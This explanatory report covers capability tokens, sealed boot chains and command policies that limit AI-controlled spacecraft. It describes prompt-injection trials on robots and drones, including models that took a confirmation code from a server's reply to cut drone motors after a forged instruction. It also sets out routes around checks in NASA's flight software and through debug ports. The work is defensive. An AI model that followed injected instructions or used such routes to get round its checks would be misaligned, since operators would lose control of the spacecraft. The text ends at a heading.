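# Capability tokens and sealed boot chains for limiting what an AI-driven spacecraft can do

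## What the two controls are and what onboard AI now does

Capability tokens and sealed boot chains are security controls that can limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does aboard a spacecraft. A capability token is an unforgeable record that authorises its holder to perform a specific action on a specific device within set limits. A component outside the AI checks the token before any hardware acts. A sealed boot chain is a start-up sequence that verifies and measures each stage of the software as it loads, and releases cryptographic keys only if the measurements match approved values. Both controls operate outside the AI model, so neither depends on the model being accurate or well behaved.

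Computer engineers have used both ideas on the ground for years. Some spacecraft operators now let neural networks steer satellites. Programmers wrote conventional flight software line by line, and a reviewer could in principle trace every command it would issue, but nobody can read a neural network that way. No public account seems to exist of a flown spacecraft that combines tokens with a sealed boot chain. The evidence on how the two would perform together therefore comes from experiments with flight software, spacecraft security requirements, one unflown prototype, and token schemes built for AI agents and laboratory machines.

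### The path of a command

On most missions, an instruction such as opening a thruster valve for four seconds starts on the ground, through a process engineers call telecommanding. Rabie describes the usual route in *An Amateur Radio Operator Told a Satellite to Play ‘Doom.’* Operators compose a digital command with specialised software, and a ground station transmits it as an encoded radio signal. An onboard receiver picks up the signal, and the spacecraft's computer decodes the command and carries it out.

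The same command can also come from a timed schedule. Operators uplink a list of commands with execution times, and the onboard computer issues each one at its set time, often while the spacecraft is out of contact. Or an onboard AI can compose the command itself from sensor data and a goal someone gave it earlier.

The flight software, meaning the programs that run the spacecraft, routes the decoded command to the propulsion program. That program applies its own rules, such as checking that the tank has pressure, and passes the command to a driver, a small program that operates one device. The driver sets a value on an electrical interface, the drive electronics put current through the valve's coil, and propellant flows. From the routing step onward, commands from the ground, the schedule and the AI can share one path and look identical. A propulsion program that receives "valve 2, four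 seconds" may be unable to determine whether an engineer, a timer or a neural network sent it, and much flight software has only weak internal boundaries for keeping the sources apart.

The token check belongs at the end of this path, in the executor, which is the last component that can stop a command before hardware acts. The issuer, the person or program that holds the key for making tokens, supplies a token that covers this valve and these four seconds. The executor drops any command that doesn't match its token or arrives without a genuine one.

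By then the boot chain has long finished, because it runs when the computer powers up or resets, before the flight software can receive anything. It affects the valve command indirectly. If the designers have put the issuer's key under the boot chain's protection and the wrong software starts, the hardware keeps the key locked, so the issuer cannot make tokens and the executor refuses every command that needs one.

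### Hashes, keys and kinds of boot

Both controls rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't prove who produced the data.

A message authentication code (MAC) supplies that proof with a short tag made and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, which isn't secret. The difference matters on a spacecraft because an intruder who copies the key from an executor that checks MACs can start producing tokens, while copying a public key doesn't give them that ability.

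To make a capability token, the issuer hashes the exact command with its parameters, places this argument digest in the token, and protects the token with a MAC or a signature. The executor will then detect any change to the command, such as a duration altered from four seconds to forty.

Start-up protection begins with a root of trust, the hardware or unchangeable code that runs first and that every later check depends on. In verified boot, also called secure boot, each stage checks the signature of the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next in protected registers, commonly inside a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), but does not necessarily stop the start-up. The spacecraft can send those records to the ground in a signed report, which is called attestation. The protected hardware can also seal a key, releasing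 it only when the recorded measurements match an approved value.

A designer might want verified and measured boot together to guard against old software. Suppose last year's flight software has a known flaw but still carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. Verified boot will start it unless the designers added a separate version check. But its measurements will differ from the approved ones, so the sealed key will stay locked.

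Developers also use "sealed" more loosely, for a set of read-only files listed with their hashes in a signed manifest. A program recomputes the hashes at start-up and compares them with the list. This detects changed files, but it doesn't withhold a key, and it works only if nobody has tampered with the checking program.

### What AI has done in orbit

How much these controls matter depends on where a model's output goes. Some models in orbit only analyse data. Phi-Sat-1, for example, discarded cloudy images before downlink. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) gives it as an early example and also describes Starcloud-1, a satellite carrying the NVIDIA H100 processors found in data centres.

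The best-known analysis flight of 2026 took place on YAM-9, a Loft Orbital satellite. Loft Orbital (2026) announced an agreement to fly AI software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for Earth-science research. The software, NAVI-Orbital, uses Gemma 3, a small Google DeepMind model that takes in images and text and produces text. The project's preprint, *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), reports what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first in-orbit demonstration of such a model working entirely onboard, on 16 April 2026. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes three cooperating programs: one coordinates the work, one classifies and summarises images, and one answers operators' questions about the results. In ground tests the system classified about 7,960 images with 88.2% accuracy, but by the start of July it had processed only two live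 captures in orbit.

Misclassifying a beach harms nobody, and neither control is much needed on a flight like this. But NAVI-Orbital's use of prompts does affect security. Operators used to give a satellite a new target by writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uplinking new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, they edit and upload a prompt, according to the preprint passages that Nield quotes. A prompt can change the system's behaviour as much as new code would, but a boot chain that measures program files at start-up would not cover a prompt uploaded afterwards.

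Other models act on the spacecraft. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reported an in-orbit test of a neural network that controlled the attitude, or orientation, of the satellite InnoCube. They trained the network in a simulator using deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a network improves by trial and error. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (November 2025) presented the test as a world first.

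The US Air Force Research Laboratory followed with its own flight. AFRL (2026) reported on 28 July that it had uplinked a neural network to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cubes, and that the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention. Handing over this control is serious because a satellite that points the wrong way can lose sunlight on its solar panels or contact with its ground station. The flight also carried two protective systems. A watchdog detects when the network approaches situations that nobody has verified and switches to a backup, and a guardrail monitors the vehicle's state and the network's outputs and intervenes near set safety boundaries. Both ran in "shadow mode", which showed AFRL how they would have responded but left the network in control. The flight is therefore good evidence that a neural network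 can control a satellite's orientation, but it did not test whether either safeguard can take control from the network in orbit.

A test on a NOVI Space satellite came closer to authorising actions before they happen. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, reported on 24 August that its Hivemind software had run onboard and led a constellation of six satellites, five of them virtual. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours, the real satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and that SAFE, a framework from the simulation company Sedaro, had approved. Sedaro's chief executive described SAFE as a predictive onboard model that lets operators validate decisions before the satellite executes them.

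That is about one command every eight minutes for a whole day. A satellite in low orbit stays in view of any one ground station for perhaps ten minutes at a time, so people on the ground could not have signed each command as it arose. At this pace, commands have to be authorized by something onboard or by people in advance. Shield AI does not say how many commands SAFE refused, or whether the satellite would have ignored a Hivemind command that lacked approval. The second omission matters more for judging the design, because a command could run without approval if the hardware path does not enforce it.

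One 2026 experiment falls between analysis and action because the AI only transcribed a spoken command, and a fixed rule triggered the response. On 27 July, radio amateurs in Oslo spoke to OPS-SAT PRETTY, an experimental European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, and it launched the 1993 video game *Doom*. ESA's *OPS-SAT PRETTY* describes a CubeSat with a reconfigurable processor, a software-defined radio and reaction wheels, which Graz University of Technology operates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Orbiting ESA satellite plays Doom after receiving voice commands*, the radio recovered the audio, a 27 MB speech-recognition model transcribed it, and a matching program searched the transcript for the trigger.

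The effort took seven runs, and the last two succeeded, both on that day. In the morning, a looped synthetic voice triggered the matcher in three of six captures. Some of those transcripts, such as "PLAY DOON", passed only because the matcher accepted near matches. In the evening, a live operator triggered it in one of five usable captures. That transcript read "AND FAR BRIEFLY PLAYING DOOM STEAM DOOM PRECIPATED", and it passed because the matcher needed only a single "DOOM".

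The published description mentions no way to verify who sent the order. The operator spoke a call sign because the law requires identification, but the matcher did not need it. The morning success came from a looped transmission, so a stranger's recording would presumably have worked too. Myle, in *Someone Told a Satellite to Play Doom. It Obeyed*, points out that authentication, replay protection and the filtering of false commands would each need rigorous validation before anyone deployed such a system. The experiment was safe because the trigger could only start a game.

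### Four threats

A model with access to the controls may issue a wrong command even when no attacker is involved. For example, a network trained in a simulator can command the wrong torque on a real satellite whose mass, friction or sensors differ from the simulated ones. Djebko and colleagues call the step from simulation to the physical satellite a significant challenge, and AFRL designed its watchdog for much the same problem.

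A sound model can also receive misleading inputs because of a failed sensor, radio noise or an attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the data so that a language model treats it as an instruction. The model then becomes a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

The trouble may lie in a different onboard component, in which case a better AI would not fix it. A compromised logging service or payload program on the same computer could send its own valve command, alter a command on its way to the driver, or replay a genuine command after its intended use.

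Finally, an outsider may transmit forged commands by radio, or get altered software aboard through an update or before launch.

Capability tokens address mistakes by the AI model, attempts to mislead it, compromised components, and commands forged by outsiders. The sealed boot chain addresses altered software, regardless of who altered it.

Neither control removes these threats completely. If a token permits a four-second burn and the model fires the thruster at the wrong moment within the permitted period, the executor will let the command through. Tokens limit the damage, and how much they limit it depends on how narrowly the issuer writes them. The boot chain measures software only at start-up, so it can't detect an attacker who later takes over a running program, and a spacecraft computer can run for months between resets.

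### ARIA, a prototype that names both controls

*ARIA* (Autonomous Reasoning & Integration Architecture), a public project, aims to use tokens and sealed boot together. The code repository, published by a developer under the username dsremo, presents an onboard reasoning system for crewed and uncrewed spacecraft. Everything reported here about ARIA's design and condition comes from the developer.

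The design has five layers, which dsremo labels propose, authorise, execute, observe and record.

- **Propose.** A language model with more than 55 software tools, for jobs such as orbital mechanics and attitude control, suggests an action.
- **Authorise.** A separate program called the constitution receives the proposal in structured form, never the model's raw text, and allows it, denies it or holds it for an operator's confirmation. Its default is to deny.
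- **Execute.** An execution guard limits how often each actuator may receive commands and handles the capability tokens, one for every tool call.
- **Observe.** An independent monitor judges every command that affects an actuator by three methods: fixed rules, statistics and a language model from a different family. Two of the three must agree. The monitor can veto a command or request a safer state, but it cannot command anything itself. If its regular signal stops, the spacecraft drops into safe mode, a reduced state that keeps power, attitude and communication and suspends other activity.
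- **Record.** An append-only log links each entry to the previous one by a hash, so that a later deletion or edit shows.

The constitution is a separate program because, in the developer's view, a clever enough input can get around any rule that exists only in the model's prompt. The tokens are meant to prevent the confused deputy problem. A tool call may pass through logging, retry and queueing software between the model and the hardware, and the record of who asked for it can get lost. A token that travels with the call lets any later layer check its authority again.

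dsremo also claims that an attacker who takes over the language model still leaves the constitution, the monitor and the log intact, because each runs as a separate process. That is plausible as far as it goes. Processes on one computer share an operating system, however, and the claim is only as good as that system's ability to keep them apart.

ARIA's developer, dsremo, puts it at technology readiness levels 3 to 5, on a nine-level scale where 3 means a proof of concept, 5 means a test of components in a relevant environment, and 9 means success in flight. ARIA has never flown. It has no radiation-hardened computer to run on, and its connection to NASA's core Flight System, a widely used flight-software framework, is "a working skeleton". The repository contains 488 test files and 715 security and service checks, but the developer wrote both these and the code, so they can't replace an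 attack by someone else. The signing keys supplied for development are public, and the developer warns that launching with them would give everyone the captain's key.

The language model runs in the cloud. The developer says that open models of the necessary quality have 70 billion parameters or more, too many for any realistic radiation-hardened processor today. Without a connection to the cloud service, ARIA can fall back on fixed rules, and an onboard model is still future work. This arrangement weakens the case for the boot chain in particular, because a start-up sequence on the spacecraft cannot measure a model in a data centre, and the company that hosts the model could replace it without changing any hash onboard. The spacecraft therefore has to rely entirely on the token check and the layers around it to limit the model, which is the component most likely to propose a bad command.

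ARIA's "sealed boot" is also sealed mainly in a loose sense so far, because connecting the boot chain to a real TPM is still on the roadmap. One folder holds the constitution, the model's standing instructions, the list of authorised people and a set of safety tests, along with a manifest containing a standard SHA-256 hash of every file. The main program checks this manifest first when it starts, and in production the system mounts the standing instructions read-only. The folder also includes the measurements that a TPM should report, which the developer intends a flight controller to use to confirm that the rules onboard are the ones people reviewed.

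## Deciding which commands the AI may issue

Every spacecraft has a command list, which covers everything its software and hardware can do on request. Someone has to review that list and decide what the AI may do alone, and those decisions form the policy. The issuer makes tokens to match the policy and the executor enforces them, so neither will detect a mistake in the policy.

### Sorting the command list

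The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry, sets rules that make it easier to sort commands. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) requires each telecommand to contain exactly one onboard function and keep the same meaning for the whole mission. This rules out toggle commands, which turn a device on or off depending on its current state. An engineer can therefore judge a command once and rely on that judgement for years.

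The natural place to start is with the hazard each command poses. ECSS calls a function mission-critical if running it wrongly, or at the wrong time, can permanently degrade the mission. A locally critical function can harm only its own part of the spacecraft.

The engineer then asks whether a later command can undo the effect. Ground controllers cannot refold an antenna once it has deployed. Other commands have an opposite that would not work in practice. For example, a satellite that has obeyed "receiver off" cannot receive "receiver on". ECSS forbids any telecommand that would permanently end the spacecraft's ability to take commands.

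The resources a command uses matter even when the command is harmless. Propellant can't be replenished the way sunlight recharges a battery, and each use of a mechanism wears it slightly.

The last factor is the time available for human approval. A satellite in low orbit can contact a given ground station only during a few short windows a day (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Satellite Intelligence*). With four evenly spaced passes, a request that the AI raises just after one pass waits almost six hours before anyone reads it. ECSS requires each mission to set two ground response times in hours, one for critical phases and one for the rest, and the design may not depend on the ground reacting faster. The spacecraft must therefore handle any event that needs a quicker response on its own, and designers still have to decide whether the AI or a fixed rule should choose that response.

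The engineer uses these four judgements to assign each command to a class. A command that does little harm in any context can always be allowed. If the harm depends on an amount or a condition that the executor can check, the command is allowed within limits. Irreversible or mission-critical commands need human approval, provided there is time to get it. The AI should never have commands that it has no legitimate use for or that would weaken the controls on it, although people on the ground may keep them.

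Some commands are too hazardous to leave to the AI and too urgent to wait for a person. For these, the designers can approve a narrow version of the command in advance, have a fixed rule trigger it, or do without it and let the satellite fall back on safe mode.

### A policy for an invented satellite

The table applies this to an imaginary 100 kg imaging satellite at an altitude of 550 km. All its figures are illustrative. It lists burns as changes in the satellite's velocity, in metres per second (m/s).

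| Command | Worst result of misuse | Reversible? | Cost | Time to decide | Class for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read housekeeping data | Crowded downlink | Yes | Negligible | Any | Always allowed |
| Enter safe mode | Lost observing time | Yes, by the ground | Hours of imaging | Seconds | Always allowed |
| Turn towards a target | Flat battery, sunlight in the telescope | Usually | Battery charge | Minutes | Within limits: 20 minutes off the Sun, telescope at least 30° from it |
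| Switch on main transmitter | Radio interference, flat battery | Yes | 40 W | Minutes | Within limits: 12 minutes, over listed stations |
| Burn of up to 0.5 m/s | Wrong orbit | Only by another burn | Propellant | Minutes to days | Within limits: 2 m/s in any 30 days |
| Burn above 0.5 m/s | Collision, empty tank | Only by another burn | Propellant | Usually days | Human approval |
| Leave safe mode | The fault returns | Yes | Little | Days | Human approval |
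| Lower the battery level that triggers safe mode | Dead satellite | Until the battery fails | None | Days | Never allowed |
| Fire the antenna release | Broken antenna | No | Single use | Days | Never allowed |
| Switch off the command receiver | Lost satellite | No | None | No need arises | Never allowed |

Entering safe mode is always allowed, even though it reduces observing time. A faulty model could keep the satellite idle for days this way, but the satellite would survive, and ECSS requires that ground operators be able to disable any individual autonomous function. Lowering the battery threshold is in the last class, although it looks like routine housekeeping, because the threshold determines when the spacecraft stops relying on its normal operations, including the AI.

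A longer list of commands needs more care because several commands can have the same physical effect. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that lets language models fly small drones. Ramos Silva and Burke sorted its 98 commands into read-only, normal, critical and emergency tiers. A command's arguments and the state of the aircraft can raise its tier, so disarming a drone in the air counts as critical. The researchers' trials showed that the command to cut the motors needed a confirmation, but the emergency stop had a mode that cut them without one. They have since closed this gap, and the drone's recovery commands, such as landing, still run without confirmation.

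Spacecraft are especially prone to this problem because their designers duplicate commands on purpose. ECSS requires redundant telecommands for mission-critical functions, sent over routes that share no path, and the ground must also be able to command each device individually. A thruster valve may therefore respond to a manoeuvre command, a valve command and a backup of either. If the policy restricts only the manoeuvre command, the AI can still open the valve with one of the others. Engineers should classify the effect and give that class to every command that produces it.

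Schedules can hide a command in a similar way. ECSS counts loading a schedule as a single function, however many telecommands the schedule contains. A policy that always allowed "load schedule" would allow every telecommand in the schedule, so each entry needs its own check.

Numerical limits also need a stated reference point. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their code mixed up altitudes above sea level, altitudes above the launch point and distances measured downward. Five times, the mix-up turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. A pointing limit on a satellite has the same weakness if one program measures angles from the Sun and another from the direction of travel.

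### What the autonomy levels settle

ECSS describes four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. At E1, the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and the spacecraft stores commands only for safety. At E2, the spacecraft runs a schedule that people prepared in advance. At E3, it adapts to onboard events, which trigger actions or control procedures. At E4, it replans the mission to reach a goal.

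At E1 and E2, people compose every command in advance. At E3, they have usually written the procedure, and an event triggers it. E4 is the only level where software assembles a sequence that people may not have reviewed, so a command policy matters most there. The Hivemind flight looks closest to E4 because the software generated its own commands.

The levels describe what a spacecraft can do but don't specify which commands it should be allowed to issue. A project that aims for E4 therefore still has to decide which thruster commands to allow. It could reasonably let the AI replan imaging at E4 while keeping propulsion on a human schedule at E2.

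### Why hazardous functions need physical inhibits

ECSS requires at least two separate command actions for a mission-critical function, typically "arm" and then "fire". This protects the spacecraft from a single stray or corrupted command, but much less from an AI that can send both, because the faulty reasoning that produced the first command will probably produce the second.

The drone trials by Ramos Silva and Burke support this. They gave models a message with forged authority that told them to cut the motors. The server rejected every forged authorisation code, but some models then requested a real confirmation code, received it in the server's reply and sent it back, which stopped the simulated drone's motors. They concluded that the second step, confirmation, should use a channel the model cannot read, but left this for future work. On a satellite, this could mean that only a person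 can send the "arm" command.

Even a well-separated pair of commands is only information, whereas an inhibit is a physical break between a source of energy and a hazardous function, such as an open relay between the battery and an explosive release, or a closed valve between the tank and the thruster. NASA has payload projects describe their inhibits in a safety data package, together with hazard reports and other mitigations. The practice has roots in launch safety, where a thruster that fires early can kill people working beside the rocket. NASA (2015) drew up an earlier set of payload requirements with the US Air Force's range-safety representatives.

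Inhibits must be independent so that they fail separately. Two independent inhibits still provide protection after one failure, and three still do after two. If one computer can open all three, a single fault in that computer can remove them all.

A token cannot replace an inhibit because the token check works only on commands. If the transistor that drives a thruster valve fails and conducts on its own, the valve opens without any command reaching the executor. A second closed valve would still hold the propellant back. Adding more tokens doesn't help, since the same executor checks them all and a bug in it would affect every check.

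Once the operators have removed the inhibits for a manoeuvre, the relays pass current for good and bad commands alike. The satellite therefore needs tokens to limit which commands run while the inhibits are off, as well as inhibits to protect against failures that bypass commands.

### Limits on totals

A limit on each command does little to prevent harm from repeated commands. The invented satellite completes about 15 orbits a day and carries enough propellant for 60 m/s over its life. A model that burned 0.5 m/s on every orbit would stay within the single-burn limit but empty the tank in eight days. ECSS requires that repeating a telecommand causes no permanent degradation, and for a command that uses propellant, the obvious way to comply is to cap total use.

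For a proposed burn of size *d*, the executor needs two conditions to hold:

*d* ≤ 0.5 m/s  and  *S* + *d* ≤ 2 m/s

Here *S* is the sum of all burns in the preceding 30 days. Suppose the AI makes full burns of 0.5 m/s on days 1, 6, 12 and 20, which brings *S* to 2 m/s. On day 24 it requests a fifth full burn. This is within the limit for a single burn, but it would bring the total to 2.5 m/s, so the executor refuses it. The first burn leaves the 30-day window on day 31, and the AI can then make another full burn.

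The cap should apply to a rolling period. If it applied to calendar months, the AI could make four full burns on 31 March and four more on 1 April, for 4 m/s in two days. Each burn should count in full whatever its direction, because a forward burn and a backward burn may cancel out in their effect on the orbit, but both use propellant. The executor should add each burn to the total before the valve opens. Otherwise, a computer reset during the burn could erase it from the count.

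Separate caps can still allow a harmful combination of commands. Say the satellite has a 100 watt-hour battery, draws 80 W, and must keep at least 30% of its charge. In low orbit it typically spends about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, according to Lin and colleagues. If it turns away from the Sun for 20 minutes just before entering the shadow, it goes 50 minutes without solar power and uses about 67 watt-hours, leaving an acceptable 33%. Running the transmitter for 12 minutes takes another 8 watt-hours and leaves 25%. Each command is within its own limit, but together they break the battery rule. The policy therefore also needs to limit use of the shared resource by refusing any command that would take the forecast charge below 30%.

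### Authorised is different from safe

A command with a genuine token may still be unsafe, for example if the AI fires a thruster at the wrong moment. The AI may also attempt something safe that nobody authorised, such as photographing a site that no customer requested.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a control for robots built around this distinction. An operator signs a structured mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, the numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model plans the work, and the system treats its proposals as untrusted. One gate checks each action against the signed mission, an independent gate checks its physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept.

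In one example, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to one nurse station, but its camera picks up a printed notice redirecting deliveries to another. The new route is free of obstacles, so a safety check would not stop the robot. The authorisation gate rejects the new destination because text from a camera cannot change a field that the operator signed.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested eleven unauthorised actions that they had designed to be physically safe, so the safety gate alone let all eleven through. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all eleven and still accepted all seven legitimate actions in the comparison. They then tried to mislead two language models in 120 trials each. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86. The authorisation gate rejected all 109.

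The variation between the models is more informative than the perfect rejection rate, since it shows how much protection an operator could lose by swapping one model for another. The trials counted an action as a violation if it fell outside the signed mission, and the gate is built to reject exactly those actions, so the perfect rate mainly shows that the code works. The actions were also symbolic, with no robot or physics simulator attached, and seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would block useful work. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary.

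The drone server similarly runs its own check on location. It keeps a separate map of the permitted zone, because the autopilot's built-in boundary gives no protection if someone has disabled it, and it checks whole flight plans against that map before uploading them. One test mission asked the models to fly 50 km north, far outside the zone. Ramos Silva and Burke report that no aircraft left the zone in 110 simulated trials of boundary violations, though that result would include any trial in which the model itself declined to go. The full set of server checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, too short a delay to justify leaving them out, at least on similar hardware.

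Neither gate can prevent every harm done with valid authority. In an early AuthGuard-R run, the person who wrote the policy allowed the robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery should be low. The model issued a return command when it shouldn't have, and the gate accepted it even though the signature and the checking code both worked. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

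Wrong information about the spacecraft can lead the executor to allow a command it should block. If the onboard orbit estimate is off by a few kilometres, the transmitter may switch on over the wrong country while the executor finds every condition satisfied. People can also sign bad commands. If an operator approves a large burn based on the AI's summary, the authorization is valid even if the summary was wrong. Before approving such a burn, the operator needs to see the exact command and measurements from a source the AI doesn't control.

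### The dispute over granting authority in advance

Any command in the "within limits" class runs on authority that someone granted earlier, perhaps weeks before. Engineers can reasonably disagree about how much the AI should be allowed to do on such authority.

The reason to let the AI issue commands without individual approval is delay. People on the ground could not have approved the Hivemind satellite's commands one by one, and deep-space missions face much longer gaps in contact. ECSS gives ten days as the typical period for which these missions should continue normal operations without contact, plus the time when the Sun blocks the radio link. Some threats also develop in seconds. If the invented satellite has a 1-newton thruster and its valve sticks open, its velocity changes by another 0.5 m/s every 50 seconds, and a person who first learns of this at the next pass is too late to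 do anything useful.

The need for speed shows only that something onboard must act, and a fixed rule may be enough. The drone server sends an aircraft home when its battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%, with no model involved. A satellite could close its second valve in the same way. Giving the AI advance authority is justified only where the right response depends on circumstances that a short rule cannot capture, as when it must choose which of several observations to drop because power is low.

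Critics of advance authority worry about situations that nobody foresaw when signing the limits, such as battery ageing. Lin and colleagues cite capacity losses of up to 25% within about six months of charging and discharging in low orbit. After a 25% loss, the invented satellite's battery holds 75 watt-hours instead of 100. The 20-minute turn that used to leave 33 watt-hours now leaves about 8, and the AI still has permission to make it. A limit on remaining charge would have prevented this, unlike the limit in minutes, but only if the designer had thought of the battery. A failed wheel or a new satellite in a neighbouring orbit may change which commands are dangerous in ways that no existing limit covers.

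Supporters can reply that the limits can change during the mission. In the first weeks after launch, the AI might only make suggestions. During routine imaging it could follow the limits in the table, and near another spacecraft it might be barred from commanding any burn. ECSS already requires that the ground be able to enable or disable an autonomous function separately for normal operations and for safe mode. In AuthGuard-R, a robot's authority also changes with the state of its task, so an action allowed before it collects a package can be forbidden after delivery. Chepuri and Srivastava would also pre-authorise a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or asking for help, under separate, narrow conditions.

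Limiting each token to a mission phase lets designers grant authority only for the circumstances they have analysed. Expiry dates help too, but they must outlast the longest planned loss of contact, so a deep-space mission has to rely on old judgements for longer than a satellite that passes a ground station every day. Surprises can still occur within a phase, so the better default is to give the AI only commands whose worst result the spacecraft can survive. The AI also must not be able to choose the phase, because it could then raise its own limits, for example by declaring an emergency that allows larger burns. Changing the phase must therefore require either human approval or a trigger based on measurements that the AI cannot alter.

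## Placing the check where no other path avoids it

A token limits the AI only if every path to the actuator goes through an executor that checks the token. Security engineers call this rule complete mediation. Suppose a program next to the AI perfectly enforces the example satellite's 30-day cap on burns. If the thruster driver also accepts messages from the camera software, anyone who takes over that software can empty the tank without presenting a token. One overlooked path breaks the rule, so the designer has to find all the paths before choosing where to put the check.

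### Tracing the paths back from the valve

An engineer who works backwards from the hardware will find the paths that the designers didn't intend, as well as the intended ones found by following the AI's commands outward. For a thruster valve, the engineer asks what can put current through the coil, what can instruct the electronics that do so, and what can influence each program or device that gives those instructions, continuing until every branch ends at a person, a sensor or a stored file.

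The nearest paths around the check are inside the flight computer. Flight programs usually exchange messages over a software bus, which delivers each message to the programs subscribed to its type. Any program that can publish the right type of message can reach the thruster program. A program that shares memory with the thruster driver can also skip the bus and call the driver's functions directly.

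Other paths around the check run through the wiring. Small satellites often stack their circuit boards on a shared connector called PC/104. According to Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) in *SATBLEED*, integrators typically can't choose which pins carry which interface, so several devices end up on one data bus. A payload computer that hosts the AI may then be able to address the thruster controller without going through the flight computer. Packets sent by radio can bypass the flight computer too. Some satellites use the CubeSat Space Protocol, which treats nearly every component as a node on a network, so a packet from the ground can go straight to one subsystem.

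Engineers use debug ports to load and inspect software during assembly, but this access may still be available after launch. Planta and colleagues found open debug ports on two of the three radio modules they examined. By their analysis, changing the configuration of one of these, the GomSpace NanoCom AX100, can also move its debug shell onto a serial line connected to another onboard device. The radio would then treat anything that device sent as debugging commands.

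Stored command sequences run some time after they are loaded. If the check happens only at loading, a program that can edit the stored file afterwards can insert a command, and the scheduler will issue it as a confused deputy. Automatic fault responses have a similar weakness. *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma* (McAmis, Willison and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional limit checker in NASA's core Flight System (cFS) that monitors telemetry and triggers an action when a value is out of range. A program that can publish a false battery reading may be able to trigger that action without sending any command to the hardware.

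The ground's override has to stay, because operators need a route that works when the executor has failed. The designer must ensure that nothing onboard can imitate it. The executor can accept ground commands under a separate key that no onboard program holds. Alternatively, a hardware decoder attached to the radio can operate the valve without a computer. The decoder keeps working if the executor fails, but its commands bypass the executor, so their safety depends entirely on the radio link's authentication.

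### One hostile component in NASA's flight software

The best evidence on how open these internal paths are comes from *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026), which examines what one malicious component could do inside the core Flight System (cFS). More than 40 NASA missions have adopted cFS, and *core Flight System (cFS) Overview* (Landau, 2024) describes it as a flight-proven framework with at least a dozen ready-made applications.

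They assumed that an attacker had already put code into one component, perhaps through a software supplier, an update or an insider. The code could use only the services normally available to a component in its position. It could not exploit a further bug, modify the framework or the operating system, or gain extra privileges. These restrictions make the findings more telling, because any harm comes from the design working as intended.

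cFS turned out to have few internal barriers. At start-up it loads every program named in a script without checking a signature, and all of them run in a single shared memory space. Every application can call functions that restart other applications, change the spacecraft's clock or send messages on the software bus. The bus checks little more than a message's format. cFS does give each application an identifier, but the identifier does not travel with the messages that the application sends.

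The researchers then wrote a hostile application and ran it in NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs real flight software against models of radios, thrusters, power systems and sensors. They carried out five experiments, and all five succeeded:

1. The application deleted, restarted and reloaded another mission application that it neither owned nor supervised.
2. It sent a command with a message type, function code and contents of its own choosing, and the receiver got no authenticated record of the sender. It also issued an event report under another application's identifier.
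3. It published a valid command for a device unrelated to its job, and the device changed state.
4. It sent a device command that the proper controller had also sent. The researchers compared the logs, telemetry and ground-station data from both cases and could not reliably tell which program had sent the command.
5. It saved its own data, reset the processor, and resumed its altered behaviour after the restart with no further instruction.

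The third result matters most for a token system because it shows a working path around any check placed earlier. The first is nearly as bad, since an attacker could delete a checker that runs as an ordinary cFS application. Because of the fourth, operators might not notice the bypass or the deletion in their records. The fifth concerns recovery after a compromise, which depends partly on the boot chain.

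Vanlyssel and colleagues also examined the 18 operational components in the simulator's default configuration and found that every one was exposed to at least one of the five kinds of attack. They include the thruster, the reaction wheels, the power system, the encryption library and OnAIR, a NASA platform for onboard AI research. Some attacks did not apply to certain components, for example because the component controlled no device. The researchers attribute these exceptions to the components' functions rather than to any security boundary.

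All the components depend on the same bus and the same executive services, so one design decision accounts for most of the score of 18 out of 18. The simulator does not reproduce every hardware protection or timing property of a real spacecraft, and a mission may have added private controls that the researchers could not see. The researchers started with the attacker already inside, so the study does not estimate how likely a break-in is. It does show that a mission using cFS in this form should not count on the framework to stop one program from reaching another's hardware.

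### Why an upstream check cannot protect the valve

Suppose a designer puts a gate between the AI and the cFS software bus. The AI requests a four-second burn and presents its token. The gate verifies the token and publishes the message "valve 2, four seconds", which the thruster program receives and executes.

Now the compromised camera software publishes the same message. The thruster program receives two copies with the same type, function code and duration, and nothing in them indicates which one passed the gate. The program can only execute both or reject both. The gate has worked correctly, and its log will show a single approved burn.

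Sending a token with each command and having the executor check it is better than having the gate add a secret marker to each approved message. In a shared memory space, other programs may be able to read the secret or copy the marker from a message on the bus. Because the token carries the proof of authority, the executor doesn't need to know who sent the command. Tokens therefore suit a bus that carries no sender identity, provided the executor can also reject copied tokens.

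ARIA, the unflown prototype, could have this problem once its connection to cFS is complete. If its execution guard publishes ordinary cFS messages and nothing downstream checks a token, another cFS application could bypass the guard.

### Other frameworks have much the same gaps

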